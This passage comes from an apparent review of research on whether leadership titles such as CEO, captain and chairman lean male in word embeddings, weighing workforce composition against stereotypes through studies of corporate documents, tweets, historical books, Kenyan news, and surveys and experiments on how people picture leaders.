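| Global 500, 2026 | 6.8% | 13.7 | 2.6 |

By this calculation, the composition account predicts a male lean for CEO two and a half times as strong with the Fortune 500 as with all American chief executives. A researcher who used the household survey might find that CEO leans much more male than headcount predicts and attribute the difference to stereotypes, while one who used the Fortune 500 might find that headcount fully explains the same lean.

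An embedding is learned only from text, so it should be compared with the share of women among the chief executives mentioned in that text, weighted by how often each is mentioned. That share is probably closer to the Fortune 500 figure than to the survey's, because the press follows large companies. It may even be lower than the Fortune 500 figure, since the largest firm run by a woman, Elevance Health, ranks 18th on the 2026 list, according to Lake, and men run all the larger ones, starting with Amazon. Fame also affects the weighting, because a few founders get more coverage than hundreds of ordinary chief executives together.

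Counting mentions, however, can hide the effect of stereotypes. Suppose editors quote male chief executives more readily because they find them more authoritative. Women's share of mentions would then be low partly because of a stereotype, but a comparison based on mentions would attribute the whole effect to gender composition. Because mentions understate the role of stereotypes and workforce figures overstate it, a careful study would use both and treat the results as the two ends of a range.

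The GloVe embedding that groups CEO with Michael and Richard was trained on web text from 2014. Women still led only 7.4% of Fortune 500 companies in 2020, so the 2026 figure is too high for a fair comparison with that embedding.

A well-known comparison from about the same time is closer to what the vectors capture. In 2015 the economist Justin Wolfers reported in *The New York Times* that men named John ran more of the companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, than women did. If press coverage matched those numbers, the name John would have appeared next to "CEO" more often than all women's names combined. An embedding trained on such text would almost certainly place the title near men's names, whatever people believed about leadership. Bloomberg found in 2023 that women now outnumbered men named John among CEOs in the smaller S&P 500, but by then the widely used static embeddings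 were years old.

It is hard to find even a rough benchmark for the other titles. Official statistics don't list "boss" as an occupation, and a figure for "captain" would have to combine the captains of ships, aircraft, army units and sports teams, weighted by how often people write about each.

### Tweets from 51 US regions and 99 countries

Comparing places avoids some of these problems because the word stays the same while the position of women varies. A quirk of "minister" that affects every embedding alike cannot produce a difference between countries. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, trained a separate word2vec embedding on English-language tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries, each US state and Washington, D.C. The country-level figures on gender gaps come from the World Economic Forum's 2018 report.

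They grouped words by theme and averaged each group's projection on a gender direction. No group consists of leadership titles, and the closest are words about government, such as minister, presidency, senate and vote, and words about the workplace. For several of the Forum's statistics, the table shows how much of the variation between countries each group's average accounts for. In every case, women fare better in countries where the words lean more female.

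| Statistic | Government words | Workplace words |
|---|---|---|
| Overall gender gap index | 30% | 17% |
| Political empowerment index | 28% | 10% |
| Women in ministerial positions | 25% | 17% |
| Women in parliament | 16% | 7% |
| Women among legislators, officials and managers | 8% | 10% |

The political results fit the composition account well. Where more ministers are women, people tweeting about ministers will more often write "she". But the link is weak in the last row, which is the closest to corporate leadership. Groups of words drawn at random from the vocabulary accounted for up to 9% of the variation in some statistic, about as much as government or workplace words did for managers. Words of praise such as "fantastic" and "outstanding" accounted for 18%.

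Several features of the method probably make the results look stronger than they are. For each theme, a program could first pick out the words that worked best in a fifth of the countries. Friedman and colleagues then measured the fit on all 99, including that fifth, and averaged five such rounds. They tested many themes against 18 statistics, so some good fits would occur by chance. Because the data are limited to English, the tweets from many countries come from an unusual part of the population and often concern politicians abroad. The amount of text varied from 98,000 tweets for Mauritius to a cap of 10 million for the largest countries.

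In their comparison of US regions, Friedman and colleagues looked for adjectives whose gender lean varied with the pay gap between women and men, and compared how dominant people had rated these adjectives. Adjectives that leaned more female where the gap was small had significantly higher dominance ratings than those that leaned more female where it was large. This means that people on Twitter associate women more with forceful words in places where women earn nearly as much as men. The same pattern held for women's share of state legislators and of the workforce.

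This is the closest the study comes to linking women's position with the language of authority, and both main accounts can explain it. People may describe women as forceful more often when women hold better-paid jobs, or people who already think of women as forceful may pay them more and elect more of them. The findings for US regions also depend on the training method. The strongest link, between the pay gap and words about threats, had a strength of 0.61 in word2vec but only 0.30 in GloVe, and Friedman and colleagues used word2vec for all their main results.

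*Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* used fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia in 82 languages and on web text in 75, and translated the standard tests, including the one that compares career words with family words. The stereotypes were stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stereotypes simply fade as societies modernise. This does not directly contradict the Twitter study, since a rich country can have few women in high office, and career words cover far more than leadership. An embedding of Spanish or English also blends text from many countries with very different shares of women in power, while the Twitter embeddings separate countries but use only one language.

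## How the association changes when more women lead

Comparing countries or occupations at one point in time can't show whether the association changes when the people in the jobs change. If the association mainly reflects who holds the jobs, a title's link to male names should weaken soon after writers start to mention women who hold the post. If beliefs about authority matter more, the link could persist for years after women are appointed, or start to weaken before then.

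### Two centuries of books

For each decade from 1910 to 1990, Garg and colleagues compared the average gender lean of a fixed list of occupations with the average of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of women in an occupation. This quantity is zero for an evenly split occupation and negative for a mostly male one. The two averages moved closely together. Occupations as a group leaned male throughout, but the lean shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share grew. According to the preprint, a lean of 0.05 towards men corresponded to a workforce of about 12% women in every decade, so the relation between women's share and lean hardly changed.

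The average covers all kinds of work. It could have fallen because of clerks and teachers while "chairman" stayed where it was.

Garg and colleagues also compared the gender associations of adjectives in every pair of decades and found a sharp change between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", became more associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words for appearance showed no clear trend.

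Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, traced these associations back to 1800. They used the same eight career words as Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, along with short lists of words for family, science and the arts. The average gender gap across the four themes fell from 0.054 to 0.019 over two centuries. Career words still leaned male at the end of the period, but less than at the start.

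The career gap narrowed because female words moved closer to career words, by about 0.0016 per decade, while the similarity between male words and career words stayed flat. This fits the history of paid work, which women entered without men leaving it. But a company has only one chief executive at a time, so a woman who gets the post takes the place of a man. If the composition account is right, CEO should therefore become less strongly linked with men as well as more strongly linked with women. Words for careers in general can't test this.

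Both studies used vectors from HistWords, a public set of historical embeddings built largely from Google Books, so they are not independent of each other. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition*, a similar study of Japanese text from 1900 to 1998, reports that words for work and politics moved closer to words for women after the war, while words for the home did not. Across all occupations and years, the correlation between women's share of a job and how strongly its word was associated with women was 0.364, which accounts for about 13% of the variation.

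These trends are good evidence that the association can change, but poor evidence about why. Any two series that rise steadily will correlate strongly. Bread prices, for example, also rose between 1950 and 1990 and would track the gender associations of occupation words quite well. Over the same decades, more women took jobs, more women wrote books, and support for keeping women at home fell in surveys. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their trend could come from writers changing their minds, from new writers replacing old ones, or from accurate reports of a world in which more women were scientists. Garg and colleagues likewise describe their work as exploratory. Better evidence about the cause would require a change with a known date and a comparison group in which it did not happen.

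### Eleven companies that appointed a woman

*Hiring women into senior leadership positions* (Lawson, Martin and colleagues, 2022) used the appointments of chief executives to date changes in leadership. The researchers collected 43,396 documents, containing 1.23 billion words, from 696 companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point between 2009 and 2018. The documents were annual reports, transcripts of calls with investors, and proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote. Forty-one of the companies had a woman as CEO in those years. Only 11 of these had appointed a woman to succeed a man and had at least three years of text both before and after the change. These 11 include General Motors, IBM, Lockheed Martin and Yahoo.

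For each of the 11, Lawson and colleagues chose two companies of similar size, age and industry that had not appointed a woman. Some matches are close, such as Ford for General Motors. Others are looser, such as the fast-food company Yum! Brands for the cosmetics retailer Ulta Beauty.

A company's documents from either before or after an appointment averaged about 980,000 words, too few to train a reliable embedding from scratch. Lawson and colleagues therefore first trained word2vec on 1.15 billion words from 657 other companies. They then continued the training separately on each company's text from before the appointment and from after it. Words that the company used often moved towards the words that appeared near them in its documents, while words that it never used kept their original vectors.

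They then averaged the cosine similarity between each of 20 female words, such as "she", "her" and "woman", and each of 100 agency words, such as "capable", "independent" and "dominant". At General Motors, this average rose after Mary Barra became CEO in January 2014, while at Ford it fell. It rose at 8 of the 11 companies that appointed a woman and at 6 of the 22 that did not.

A regression combines the two comparisons, before against after and one group against the other:

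association = β₁ × period + β₂ × group + β₃ × (period × group)

Period is 0 before the appointment and 1 after it, and group is 1 for companies that appointed a woman. β₃ measures how much more the association changed at those companies than at the others. Lawson and colleagues estimated it with 27 combinations of word lists and vector sizes, each with 1,000 random selections of comparison companies. The standardised β₃ averaged 0.226 over these 27,000 estimates.

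The size of the change is easier to judge against the original similarities. Each figure in the table is an average cosine similarity with the female words.

| Compared with female words | Woman appointed: before | After | No woman appointed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive agency words | 0.0547 | 0.0549 | 0.0548 | 0.0544 |
| Negative agency words | 0.0397 | 0.0395 | 0.0398 | 0.0394 |
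| Words for warmth | 0.0647 | 0.0648 | 0.0647 | 0.0646 |

For positive agency words, the average rose by 0.0002 at the 11 companies that appointed a woman and fell by 0.0004 at the matched companies that did not. About two thirds of the difference comes from the fall at the matched companies. The comparison is legitimate if the average would also have fallen at the 11 companies without their new CEOs, but the result depends heavily on how well the matches were chosen.

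Lawson and colleagues found that women's stronger link with agency did not come with a weaker link to words such as "kind" and "caring". The coefficient for warmth, in the last row, was slightly positive, at 0.050. A weaker link was plausible because women in authority are often liked less when people see them as forceful. The effect was also larger for positive agency words (0.236) than for negative ones such as "aggressive" (0.078), but the evidence for the second figure is very limited because only four of the eight negative words had vectors.

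### How strong the company evidence is

Lawson and colleagues report a t-statistic of 489.96 for their main result. A t-statistic divides an average by its standard error, and anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. They got theirs by treating the 27,000 estimates as 27,000 observations:

t = 0.226 / (0.076 / √27,000) ≈ 490

Here 0.076 is the standard deviation of the estimates. Four times as many random selections would have doubled t to about 980 without adding any companies. The estimates also vary less than they should. Lawson and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for Hiring women into senior leadership positions* that every selection contains the same 11 companies that appointed women, and only the comparison companies change. The 0.076 therefore leaves out the main uncertainty, which is whether 11 other companies that appointed women would have shown the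 same result.

The 33 companies supply only 66 scores, one before and one after for each. If the coefficient is standardised in the usual way, 66 unrelated scores would give it a standard error of about 0.19 and a t of about 1.2, which is far from significant. This standard error is too large, because comparing each company with itself removes lasting differences between companies.

Counting rises and falls uses this pairing and needs few assumptions. The association rose at 14 of the 33 companies, including 8 of the 11 with a new female CEO. If the 14 rises had been scattered at random, 8 or more would have landed among those 11 companies 1.7% of the time. Including results at least as unlikely in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.02. This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but it is fragile, because the p-value would have been about 0.06 if one of those eight rises had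 been a fall.

The direction of the result holds up well when the method changes. The coefficient stays positive when any one of the 11 companies is left out, and in all 180 versions of a further check on the training settings. Its size is much less stable, ranging from 0.024 to 0.493 across those versions. Word2vec starts from random numbers, and in one set-up, changing only those numbers moved the coefficient from 0.084 to 0.420.

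The word lists are another reason to doubt the result. In the companies' documents, "her" and "she" make up about 90% of all uses of the 20 female words, yet each of the 20 counts equally in the average. The female list leaves out "Ms.", although the male list includes "Mr.", because "ms" can also stand for Mississippi or multiple sclerosis. Adding it lowered the coefficient to 0.178. Many agency words are also very rare: "assertive" occurs five times and "brave" six times in all the text used to update the vectors.

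The common agency words often have little to do with character. "Direct", "determined" and "independence" moved furthest towards female words at the companies that appointed women. In a proxy statement, the board typically reports that it has determined that a director is independent, meaning free of business ties to the company. When the director is a woman, that sentence brings female words closer to two agency words without describing her personality. The paper's abstract gives "independent" and "confident" as examples of positive traits that became more strongly linked with women, but both words moved slightly away from female words at these companies.

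### A new view of women or a new person in the job

In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Hiring Female CEOs Changes How Companies Talk About Women*, Ashley Martin, a co-author of the research, says S&P 500 companies spend a billion dollars a year on diversity training and efforts to reduce stereotypes. She suggests that appointing a female CEO might have the same effect. That would be true only if the appointment caused the change in language and the change extends to women other than the CEO.

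A company that was already becoming friendlier to women could have both appointed a woman and changed its language for that reason. Lawson and colleagues looked for a rise before the appointments and found none, which makes this explanation less likely. Companies choose what they publish, and they have good reason to praise a new chief executive. An excerpt in the supplement describes Heather Bresch, the CEO of the drug company Mylan, as having "distinguished herself as the leader within the generics industry". "Herself" is one of the 20 female words and occurs only 241 times in the documents, so a few sentences like this can shift its vector.

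The simplest explanation is that sentences about the chief executive now contain "she". Lawson and colleagues give several reasons to think more is going on. One is that the link between male words and agency did not weaken, as it should have if "she" had merely replaced "he" in the same sentences. But "he", "his" and "him" are nearly three times as common in these documents as "she", "her" and "hers", so replacing one man with a prominent woman changes the contexts of the male words only slightly, even if it changes those of the female words a good deal.

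The researchers also adjusted for how often female words occurred, and the coefficient was almost unchanged at 0.220. This rules out the number of mentions as the explanation, but a company could mention women as often as before and now mostly mean its CEO. Their third reason is that the words whose association changed most were adjectives that describe traits, such as "tough" and "decisive", rather than verbs of action, but descriptions of one person contain such adjectives too.

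The half-yearly figures are more suggestive. The association kept rising until about two and a half years after the appointment, whereas Lawson and colleagues would expect mentions of a new CEO to have their strongest effect at the start. But these figures pool all the companies' text, so companies that published more in a half-year count for more. A clearer test would be to delete every sentence about the chief executive and retrain the vectors. If female words still moved towards agency, the change would extend to other women. Lawson and colleagues have published their similarity scores and code but not the text, so anyone running this test would have to collect the documents again.

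The study is at best indirect evidence about the male association of leadership titles, because it did not measure the position of "CEO". The nearest word on its agency list is "leader", which moved away from female words in both groups, by 0.0007 where a woman took over and by 0.0011 where none did. As it stands, the result favours the composition account, because a change in who holds a post was followed by a small change in the words that appear near female words, and the data can be explained without anyone having changed their beliefs about women.

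### Women on company boards

The second study in the same paper covers far more companies. Lawson and colleagues trained word2vec on documents from 345 randomly chosen companies, then updated the model for the other companies in overlapping three-year windows, from 2009–2011 to 2016–2018. They compared the resulting 2,286 observations of 328 companies with the share of women on each board.

The study used panel vector autoregression, which predicts each quantity from the previous values of all of them. It can therefore estimate separately whether more women on the board precede a stronger link between women and agency, and whether a stronger link precedes more women on the board. A rise of one standard deviation in women's share, or roughly one more woman on a board of ten, was followed by a total rise of 0.31 standard deviations in the link over the next seven windows. In the other direction,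 a rise of one standard deviation in the link was followed by an increase of one percentage point in women's share. The link between women and warmth did not change significantly.

The main estimate is barely significant (p = 0.039). In the supplement, two other versions of the model give p-values of 0.084 and 0.043, and leaving out the few companies that also appear in the CEO study gives 0.068. The overlapping windows also make it harder to tell the order of events. The scores for 2009–2011 and 2010–2012 share two years of documents, so the "previous" value comes largely from the same text as the current one.

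Lawson and colleagues see the board result as a sign that the change reaches beyond the CEO, since annual reports and investor calls rarely discuss individual directors at length. But proxy statements do, and one excerpt in the supplement says that a Mrs Taylor's experience in financial management "makes her an effective member of the audit committee". "Effective" is the most frequent agency word in the companies' documents, and each woman who joins a board adds another short biography of this kind. The board study is therefore ambiguous in the same way as the CEO study, though its numbers are better.

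### Women in politics

Political offices offer a more direct test, because newspapers cover them constantly and have less reason than a company to flatter the people who hold them. In a study of tweets from 99 countries, Friedman and colleagues compared the gender associations of themed groups of words with the share of the previous 50 years in which a woman had been head of state. They found no strong correlation for any group. A single woman in the top office may not be enough to change these associations, but this is a weak test because most of those years came before Twitter existed.

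In *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders*, Pair, Vicas and colleagues (2021) trained embeddings on articles from 1998 to 2019 in the *Daily Nation*, Kenya's most widely read newspaper, and measured the gender lean of 35 leadership words, including captain, boss, chief, executive, manager and governor. The words leaned male, but less so as women won more seats in parliament. Across seven three-year periods, the male lean correlated with the gap between men's and women's seats at 0.89 in GloVe and 0.84 in word2vec. With a separate GloVe embedding for each of the 22 years, the correlation was 0.74.

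Here too, any two steadily changing series would correlate, and there are only seven periods. But Kenya has an advantage over the American trends, because part of the increase in women's seats came from the 2010 constitution, which reserved 47 seats in the National Assembly for women. Their numbers rose most sharply between 2012 and 2013. Public opinion moved the other way, with a growing share of both men and women strongly agreeing in surveys between 2005 and 2017 that men make better political leaders.

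The gender associations of titles in the newspaper followed the number of women in office, while the beliefs people reported moved in the opposite direction. This is the best evidence from any of these studies that the gender associations of leadership words can change with the number of women leaders alone. However, the journalists of the *Daily Nation* may hold different views from the people surveyed, and the associations moved back towards men in 2016–2018.

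Pair and colleagues used a program to rate the sentences around politicians' names in media coverage. They found that as more women took office, the share of negative sentences grew for women relative to men. The program's ratings matched those of human readers on only 59% of a sample of 560 sentences, so the finding is tentative. Similarly, *Male Majority, Female Majority, or Gender Diversity in Organizations* reports that women in leadership positions agreed more with negative stereotypes of female leaders where a larger share of top leaders were women, although agreement was low overall.

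Words for influence, such as "powerful", "authoritative" and "commanding", stayed closer to men in the *Daily Nation* throughout, with no trend in either direction.

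## Surveys and experiments on how people picture leaders

Newspaper text can link leadership words with men even if its writers and readers no longer think of leaders as men. To learn what people think, researchers have to ask them or observe how they respond. Psychologists began doing this in the early 1970s, about forty years before word2vec.

### "Think manager, think male"

The psychologist Virginia Schein introduced the best-known method in 1973. One group rates successful middle managers on 92 traits, such as ambitious, aggressive, modest and kind. A second group rates men in general on the same traits, and a third rates women in general. The researcher averages each group's ratings for each trait and checks how closely the averages for managers match those for men and those for women. Because each person rates only one of the three, participants cannot easily tell that the study is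 about gender and leadership.

The method is similar to comparing word vectors, because managers, men and women each end up as a list of 92 numbers. Agreement between two lists is measured by the intraclass correlation:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

B reflects how much the traits differ in their average rating across the two lists, and W reflects how much the two lists disagree about the same trait. The table shows invented ratings on a five-point scale.

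| | Aggressive | Ambitious | Modest | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Men | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Women | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

For managers and men, B is 2.83 and W is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.84. For managers and women, B is 0.67 and W is 2, so the correlation is −0.50. Identical lists would have a correlation of 1.

Schein first studied male managers. Their picture of a successful manager correlated at 0.62 with their picture of men and at only 0.06 with their picture of women. Among female managers, whom Schein studied two years later, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.30.

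*Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?* (Koenig, Eagly and colleagues, 2011) combined 40 studies that used Schein's method. On average, ratings of leaders correlated at 0.62 with ratings of men and 0.25 with ratings of women. The paper also analysed 22 studies in which people rated leaders separately on agency and on communion (traits such as warmth and compassion). Leaders scored 1.55 standard deviations higher on agency. That figure is probably too high because small studies with large effects were overrepresented, but the gap was still 1.15 after correcting for this.

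Male and female participants largely agreed that leaders resemble men (similarity scores of 0.63 and 0.58, respectively). They disagreed about women, whose similarity to leaders was 0.11 for male participants and 0.37 for female ones. *Think manager—think male* reports the same association between leaders and men outside the United States, among management students of both sexes in Japan and China.

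Over the years, people came to see leaders as more similar to women, while the perceived similarity between leaders and men did not change. In two centuries of books, female words likewise moved closer to career words, while male words stayed at the same distance. But Koenig and colleagues found no significant link between people's perceptions of leaders and the share of a country's managers who were women. This counts against the idea that these perceptions simply follow the share of women in management, although the test was weak because so many of the samples were American.

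### Captains, company presidents and chief executives

Studies that use Schein's method usually ask about managers in general. Seven other studies asked people to rate particular jobs, including some close to the titles studied in embeddings, on a seven-point scale from very masculine to very feminine. The table uses figures that Koenig and colleagues collected. It shows how many standard deviations each job's average rating lay from the middle of the scale. Positive numbers are on the masculine side, and years are publication years.

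| | US, 1975 | US, 1993 | France, 2000 | Spain, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat captain | 3.91 | 2.44 | 2.35 | 2.03 |
| Company president | 9.06 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Mayor | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Head librarian | −1.59 | −1.66 | −1.03 | −0.09 |

The 9.06 for company president has the same weakness as the effect size d in SC-WEAT, since both rise when the values vary less. An average rating can be at most three points from the middle of the scale, so the standard deviation must have been about 0.33 or less, and nearly everyone in 1975 must have given the same answer. The fall to 1.22 may therefore reflect growing disagreement among participants as well as a less masculine average.

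People rated head librarians as feminine, so authority alone does not make a job masculine in people's minds. In another American study, from 1999, plant managers scored 1.77 and human resources managers −0.31. The kind of work and who usually does it evidently matter a great deal. Koenig and colleagues suggest that boat captains score so high partly because the job is outdoors and may require physical strength. If so, people's picture of a captain as a man may have less to do with command than it seems.

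Two studies applied Schein's method to successful CEOs. Descriptions of CEOs correlated with descriptions of men at 0.93 and 0.80, and with descriptions of women at 0.19 and 0.18. In the study with the 0.93 correlation, the figures for middle managers were only 0.39 for men and 0.01 for women, so people saw CEOs as much more like men than middle managers were, and slightly more like women. The two studies are limited but direct evidence that people have held the association between CEOs and men that appears in embeddings.

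A 2000 experiment by Rudman and Kilanski, which Koenig and colleagues describe, comes closer to the grouping of CEO with Michael and Richard. Participants, especially men, were quicker to pair male names with roles of authority and female names with subordinate roles. The habit of printing titles before names cannot directly explain this result, since participants were responding to words, not writing news reports, though they had spent years reading text that printed titles this way.

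### Competence and agency in opinion polls

*Gender Stereotypes Have Changed* (Eagly, Nater and colleagues, 2020) combined 16 nationally representative American polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents in total. The polls asked whether traits were truer of women, truer of men or equally true of both. Over the seven decades, more people came to see women and men as equally competent. Among those who saw a difference, a growing share thought women were more competent.

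Beliefs about agency (traits such as ambition and courage) changed little, and respondents continued to see men as more agentic by about the same margin. They increasingly saw women as more communal (affectionate and emotional). Eagly, in an article by Anyaso for Northwestern University, says that most leadership roles require more agency than communion. A board could therefore believe that a woman is as intelligent as her male rival and still think he is the more natural chief executive.

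The polls and the studies of leaders are consistent if people's picture of leaders has changed more than their picture of women. Koenig and colleagues conclude that it has, and suggest that people now expect leaders to be sensitive and understanding as well as forceful. The polls also match one trend in historical embeddings, where words for intelligence moved closer to words for women after the 1960s.

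### Role congruity theory

Alice Eagly and Steven Karau set out the consequences of this mismatch in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (2002). People expect women to be communal and leaders to be agentic, so they see women as less suitable candidates for leadership and judge forceful behaviour less favourably when the leader is a woman. But a woman who acts gently may seem too weak to lead.

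A job title's association with men could reflect the belief that women are less suitable as leaders, but it can't show that women who do lead are judged more harshly, because "she was a decisive CEO" and "she was a ruthless CEO" both bring "CEO" closer to "she".

The mismatch may also affect what people notice. *Female first, leader second?* (Scott and Brown, 2006) reports three studies in which people had difficulty connecting agentic behaviour with leadership traits when the person was a woman. A journalist with the same difficulty might describe a female executive's actions without calling her a leader, which would weaken the link between women and leadership words in print.

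### Social role theory

Role congruity theory starts from existing stereotypes. Social role theory, which Eagly developed with Valerie Steffen in the 1980s, attempts to explain where they come from. It holds that the distribution of jobs between men and women produces beliefs about their character. People see that women more often look after children, for example, and infer that women are caring by nature, and they see that men more often run companies and infer that men are forceful.

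Beliefs about who is fit to lead can also affect who is appointed, and the resulting workforce then appears to confirm those beliefs.

In *Evidence for the Social Role Theory of Stereotype Content* (2014), Koenig and Eagly tested the theory by varying the jobs that the same group was expected to hold. They told 623 Americans that demographers expected some group, such as white women, to become especially common in certain occupations within 25 to 30 years. Participants then predicted how people would typically see that group in 2040. The experiment paired each of six groups with each of six sets of jobs, and each set was typical of one of the groups at the time. The table shows four of the 36 combinations, with average ratings of agency on a seven-point scale.

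| | As teachers, homemakers and nurses | As business professionals, lawyers and politicians |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 3.04 | 4.52 |
| White men | 2.94 | 4.92 |

The assigned jobs explained about four times as much of the variation in agency as the groups did. Participants expected white men who became teachers, homemakers and nurses to seem no more agentic than white women in those roles. In the business and political jobs, men still scored 0.40 higher than women, but with fewer than 20 people per combination of job and group, this difference is about as large as its standard error.

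The experiment shows what people think would happen to stereotypes, which may differ from what does happen. Participants were also asked to accept the prediction about jobs and had little other information. The agency scale consisted of "dominant", "arrogant", "boastful", "egotistical" and "daring", so a high score is weak evidence that participants considered a group suited to office.

*Typical Roles and Intergroup Relations Shape Stereotypes* (2019) used invented groups to avoid existing beliefs about men and women. According to Contexts' *Role, Status or Cooperation?*, participants read about groups with contrasting roles, such as warriors and caretakers or hunters and healers, and then rated their typical attributes. The roles shaped the stereotypes even when participants also knew each group's status and how cooperative it was. Since the groups were new to participants, the stereotypes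 must have come from the roles, which is strong evidence that the first stage of the process can occur.

Evidence from elected office is more mixed. Koenig and colleagues describe research in West Bengal, where the government required some villages to elect a woman as chief councillor. People in those villages came to see female leaders as more effective, and their automatic association of men with leadership weakened. In Kenya, the belief that men make better political leaders strengthened while more women entered parliament.

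Critics object that women's roles in the United States changed enormously in the 20th century while gender stereotypes changed little. Koenig and Eagly reply that most women who took paid work became secretaries, nurses, teachers and cashiers, jobs that people associate more with warmth than with command. The theory would then predict little change in women's perceived agency, which is what the polls show. The reply is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any stable stereotype can be attributed to roles that did not change enough.

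If social role theory is right, people's ratings of jobs may predict embedding scores better than the current share of women does because beliefs still reflect the shares of earlier decades. Researchers could test this by adding each job's share of women twenty or thirty years earlier to the regression. If the ratings then lost their advantage, the apparent effect of stereotypes would be largely a delayed effect of the share of women in each job.

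### "Chairman" and "chair"

Two experiments changed only the leader's title. In *She is the chair(man)*, Archer and Kam (2022) gave 1,753 people a short description of "Chair Simmons" or "Chairman Simmons", a hypothetical leader whose first name was Taylor or Pat, names that suit either gender. Simmons headed a paperclip company, a committee of a state legislature or a university's sociology department, according to the researchers' account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Participants then wrote five sentences about Simmons's typical morning, and their pronouns showed which gender they had assumed.

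A little more than half of the participants who read "Chair" assumed Simmons was a man, and "Chairman" made this assumption more common. With participants split evenly between the titles, a difference of about five percentage points would have been statistically significant, so a significant effect could still be small.

An embedding trained on the participants' sentences would place "chairman" closer to "he" than it would place "chair", although both titles described the same job. This suggests that spelling may affect the vector for "chairman" in another indirect way, by leading people who see "man" in the title to write "he".

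Participants may have sensibly inferred Simmons's gender from ordinary usage rather than from a stereotype. Women in the post often go by another title, so "Chairman Simmons" is more likely to be a man than "Chair Simmons" is.

The second experiment, with 1,000 people, removed this uncertainty by making the leader's gender clear. Participants read about the new head of a legislative committee, John or Joan Davenport. The text called the leader "chair" or "chairman" and used pronouns that matched the name. After giving their opinions of the leader, participants took a surprise test on the leader's name, with the options John, Joan, Joseph, Josie and "Don't know".

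Archer and Kam found that "chairman" improved recall only when the leader was a man. In their account for SPSP, they add that the title made recall of the woman less accurate, with more people wrongly remembering her as a man. Guessing may explain part of this result. Someone who remembers only a short name beginning with "Jo" and the word "chairman" may guess John, which would raise the score for the man and lower it for the woman. The effect would still matter in practice, because a reader who guesses this way may later tell others that a man got the job.

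Neither experiment found a significant difference between male and female participants in the effect of the title, but a difference could still exist. If half of the 1,753 people in the writing experiment were women, the experiment would usually have failed to detect a gap of less than about nine percentage points between the effects on men and on women. The result is also compatible with the large difference between men and women in Schein's studies, which were about traits rather than the likely gender of a person with a particular title.

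### Beliefs and the words people choose

Experiments, unlike embeddings, can measure a belief separately from the language that expresses it. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, von der Malsburg et al. (2020) asked one group how likely each candidate was to win. A second group completed a passage about the next president, and a third read passages that referred to the next president as "he", "she" or "they". Even when people expected Hillary Clinton to win, writers rarely used "she", and readers slowed down when they reached it.

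This matters for the text-pattern account because it shows that writers can favor male words even when they don't expect a man to hold the office. An embedding trained on such passages would place "president" close to "he", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the writers expected a man to win.

Text has its own advantages. Researchers can still study books from 1910, but they can no longer survey the people who read them. Most writers also did not know that anyone would study their pronouns, whereas people who answer questions about women and leadership may hide views they expect others to disapprove of. Koenig and colleagues note that this risk is greater when participants rate jobs directly as masculine or feminine than when they use Schein's method. The two kinds of evidence also describe different populations, because text comes from people who get published, while many of the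 psychological studies rely on students.

### Whose associations the Google News embedding resembles

Published text might reflect men's associations more than women's. Two researchers tested this with the Small World of Words, a survey in which people see a cue word and give the first three words that come to mind. They used answers from 37,645 people aged roughly 24 to 47, including 23,702 women. For each person, they calculated the average cosine distance between the cues and the responses in the Google News embedding, which is smaller when the embedding places them closer together.

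The mean distance was 0.2588 for men and 0.2620 for women, a gap of only about 0.06 standard deviations. If one picked a man and a woman at random, the man's responses would be closer to the cues about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The gap is highly significant because the sample is so large, but it is far too small to support the researchers' conclusion that the embedding "predominantly" reflects the male participants' view of the world.

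It is also unclear whether the distance measures a view of the world. Someone who answers "sofa" with "couch" will score closer than someone who answers "comfort", because embeddings place near-synonyms together. A slight difference in how often men and women give synonyms could produce the whole gap. The researchers did not control for education or native language, which could also affect how often people give synonyms. They did not analyse leadership words separately either. Comparing men's and women's responses to cues such as "captain" and "boss" would be more informative, especially if one group named men more often than the other.

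## Leadership words in current embedding and language models

Developers of search and hiring software have largely stopped using GloVe and the Google News embedding. Many now use text-embedding models, which give a single vector to a whole phrase, résumé or article, or chat models, which reply in sentences. Leadership titles are still associated with men in the vectors of most of the models that researchers have tested. But when researchers ask chat models to judge a man and a woman with the same qualifications, the answers favour the woman more often than the man.

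### Nine text-embedding models from 2024

*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) measured how much closer nearly 60 occupations were to "woman" than to "man", and to "girl" than to "boy", in nine models. The list includes all twelve occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found at the male end of the word2vec news embedding, among them captain and boss, so the study also shows whether those associations persist in newer models.

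| Model | Most male occupations |
|---|---|
| AI21 | captain, maestro, mechanic |
| Amazon Titan | maestro, manager, captain |
| BAAI bge-large-zh | boss, CEO, manager |
| Cohere | captain, manager, skipper |
| Voyage AI | mechanic, chief, skipper |
| OpenAI ada-002 | manager |
| Google BERT-large | protégé, mechanic, tailor |
| msmarco-distilbert | philosopher, janitor, magician |
| Meta Llama 2 | none (boss, cook and baker lean least female) |

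Leadership titles are among the most male words in six of the nine models, but CEO is one of these words only in the model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). The "zh" in that model's name marks it as the version for Chinese text, so its results are weak evidence about English titles. It also places sheriff among the most female occupations. In the OpenAI and Meta models, CEO leans female.

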